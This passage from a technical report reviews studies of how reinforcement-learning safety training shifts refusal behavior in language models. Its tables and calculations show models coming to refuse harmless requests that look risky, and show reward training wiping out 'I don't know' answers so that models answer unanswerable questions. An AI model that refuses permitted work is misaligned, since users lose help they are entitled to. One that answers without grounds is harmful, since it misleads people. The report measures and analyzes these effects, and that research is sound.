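
| Model | Attacks resisted, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Programming, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3%, 99.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 59.1%, 61.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6%, 100% | 42.2%, 41.4% | 45.1%, 45.1% |
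| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7%, 98.7% | 66.3%, 66.4% | 51.8%, 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8%, 99.9% | 77.6%, 78.6% | 69.5%, 70.3% |

Control runs on the larger Llama model show that the reward produced these gains. With random rewards, the model resisted 85.2% of attacks, close to the original model's 84.3%, although GRPO still compared answers within each prompt. When Shen and colleagues rewarded high entropy instead, resistance fell to 72.1%.

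The reward doesn't depend on whether a request is harmful, so it can also favor a stock refusal over a less predictable helpful answer. Shen and colleagues report that longer training increased the risk of refusing harmless requests. They stopped after 30 steps and did not run an over-refusal benchmark. Good scores on mathematics and programming questions don't rule out the problem, because these questions rarely resemble harmful requests.

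### "I don't know" disappears without a comparison group

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that ordinary training on mathematics made models answer questions that have no answer. They use "refusal" for declining to answer such questions, which this report calls abstention. On one set of unanswerable math problems, the abstention rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

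The reward can explain the loss of refusals, because all the training problems in the standard run were supposed to have answers, and "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer. Comparison with other answers to the same prompt can't explain it, because the training used PPO with a learned critic and only one rollout per prompt.

The fix was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and reward only "I don't know" on those. The table compares abstention rates after training with and without these problems.

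| Model | Unanswerable math, without and with | Unanswerable factual questions, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. With 30%, its average abstention rate on unanswerable questions reached about 90%. The fix also usually lowered accuracy on answerable math problems by up to 5 percentage points, and by as much as 10 on one small test set.

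Later work supports the finding with a different estimator. In the TruthRL experiments, GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward also nearly eliminated abstention. Those experiments used factual questions, so they confirm the direction of the effect but don't replicate the study.

### Training on harmful requests changes harmless ones

Over-refusal can also develop without a comparison group. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used PPO to train an "uncensored" 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests. They mixed in harmless prompts, either taken from the general instruction set Alpaca or rewritten from the harmful training prompts.

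| Share refused | Before training | With Alpaca | With harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 15.5% | 99.7% | 90.3% |
| Harmless requests that look risky (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmless requests from JailbreakBench | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model trained with Alpaca refused almost every harmless request that looked risky, but it did not refuse any school mathematics problems. A designer who tested only mathematics would have missed these refusals.

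Xue and colleagues attribute refusals of harmless requests to the harmless wording in harmful ones. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and training can associate these with refusing. In a separate supervised experiment, they trained the Llama model only on refusals of harmful requests. It then refused 100% of the harmless rewrites of those requests, up from 3.6%.

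Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model during supervised training. The gradients from harmful examples aligned better with the gradient for refusing harmless requests that looked risky than with the gradient for helping with them. Learning to refuse a harmful request can therefore make the model more likely to refuse a harmless one, even if all the training labels are right.

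Results from Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that GRPO has the same side effect. The table shows four reasoning models before and after ordinary GRPO safety training.

| Model | Harmful answers on HarmBench, before and after | Harmless requests refused on XSTest, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2%, 32.6% | 0.8%, 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1%, 27.7% | 0.4%, 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0%, 31.9% | 1.2%, 6.4% |
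| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3%, 18.8% | 0.4%, 25.6% |

The models whose harmful answers fell most also had the largest increases in wrong refusals. In another set of runs on Qwen3-8B, one version of the paper's own method refused 14.4% of the harmless requests. The refusal rate fell to 1.2% with a reward on harmless prompts that depended on usefulness as well as safety, and a KL anchor on those prompts, even though every version compared answers to the same prompt.

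In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) saw a behavior spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on both kinds of prompts, using eight rollouts for each prompt. On harmful prompts, an early version of their reward favored exploring the harmful request in the reasoning before giving a safe answer. On harmless prompts, where no reward favored harmful reasoning, the reasoning also became more harmful and the answers became less helpful.

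None of these 2026 studies varied the comparison group. They show that training on one kind of prompt changes behavior on another, but not whether the size of that change depends on the baseline.

### When harmless prompts push back

Harmless prompts in the batch can limit over-refusal, but their effect is weak at first. If the model refuses them 1% of the time, their groups lower the log-odds of refusing by about 0.01 per rollout. Harmful prompts that the model refuses half the time raise the log-odds of refusing them by 0.25 per rollout.

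Suppose the batch has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and an update on a harmful prompt shifts refusals of harmless prompts half as far as an update on a harmless prompt does. The one-half is only an illustration, though Bottman and Oblomkov measured a stronger coupling, 0.89, between correct and faulty programs. While the model refuses half of the harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones rise until the opposing updates balance, at about 15%. Once it refuses nearly all harmful requests, the updates from those requests shrink, and the updates from harmless prompts can bring the rate back down.

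Replacing the prompt mean with the batch mean leaves this balance point unchanged. Dividing by each prompt's spread lowers it to about 11% with groups of eight, because the division gives more weight to prompts where refusals are still rare. With a larger coupling, or more harmful prompts than harmless ones, the harmless groups may not stop the rise. These are calculations for a simplified model, and no experiment has tested them on refusals.

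They also suggest a risk in discarding harmless prompts that the model always answers well. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) leaves out prompts with a success rate of 0 or 1 because they contribute no gradient. That is true when the program measures the rate, but if the model later began to refuse a harmless prompt that had a perfect score, that prompt would contribute a gradient against refusal, unless the program had permanently removed it.

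### The closest experiments

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with three alternatives to GRPO designed to keep a training signal when rewards in a group are nearly equal. These models refused 1.6%, 2.4% and 2.4% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 2.0% for GRPO, so each differed from GRPO by one request. None of the three reduced the average safety error. This is some evidence that the advantage formula matters little here, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing the prompt mean with the batch mean.

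*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRPO, a method that gives each answer to a prompt a weight proportional to e^(−r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and a smaller λ puts more emphasis on failures. If seven of eight rollouts refuse a harmful request and earn 1, and the eighth complies and earns 0, the failure has 51% of the weight when λ is 0.5, instead of 12.5%. Refusals trained with FRPO survived later fine-tuning on other tasks better than those trained with GRPO. How a method uses a group can therefore affect how durable refusals are, even if the group's members stay the same. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, however, the weights are equal and there is still no difference in reward to compare.

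Studies that vary the normalization have focused on reasoning. *Part I* (2025) compared prompt-level with batch-level normalization. *Magistral* (2025) compared normalizing advantages within each prompt, across a small batch, and not at all, and found no significant difference in test performance or in how quickly answers grew longer. Those measures don't show whether refusals changed.
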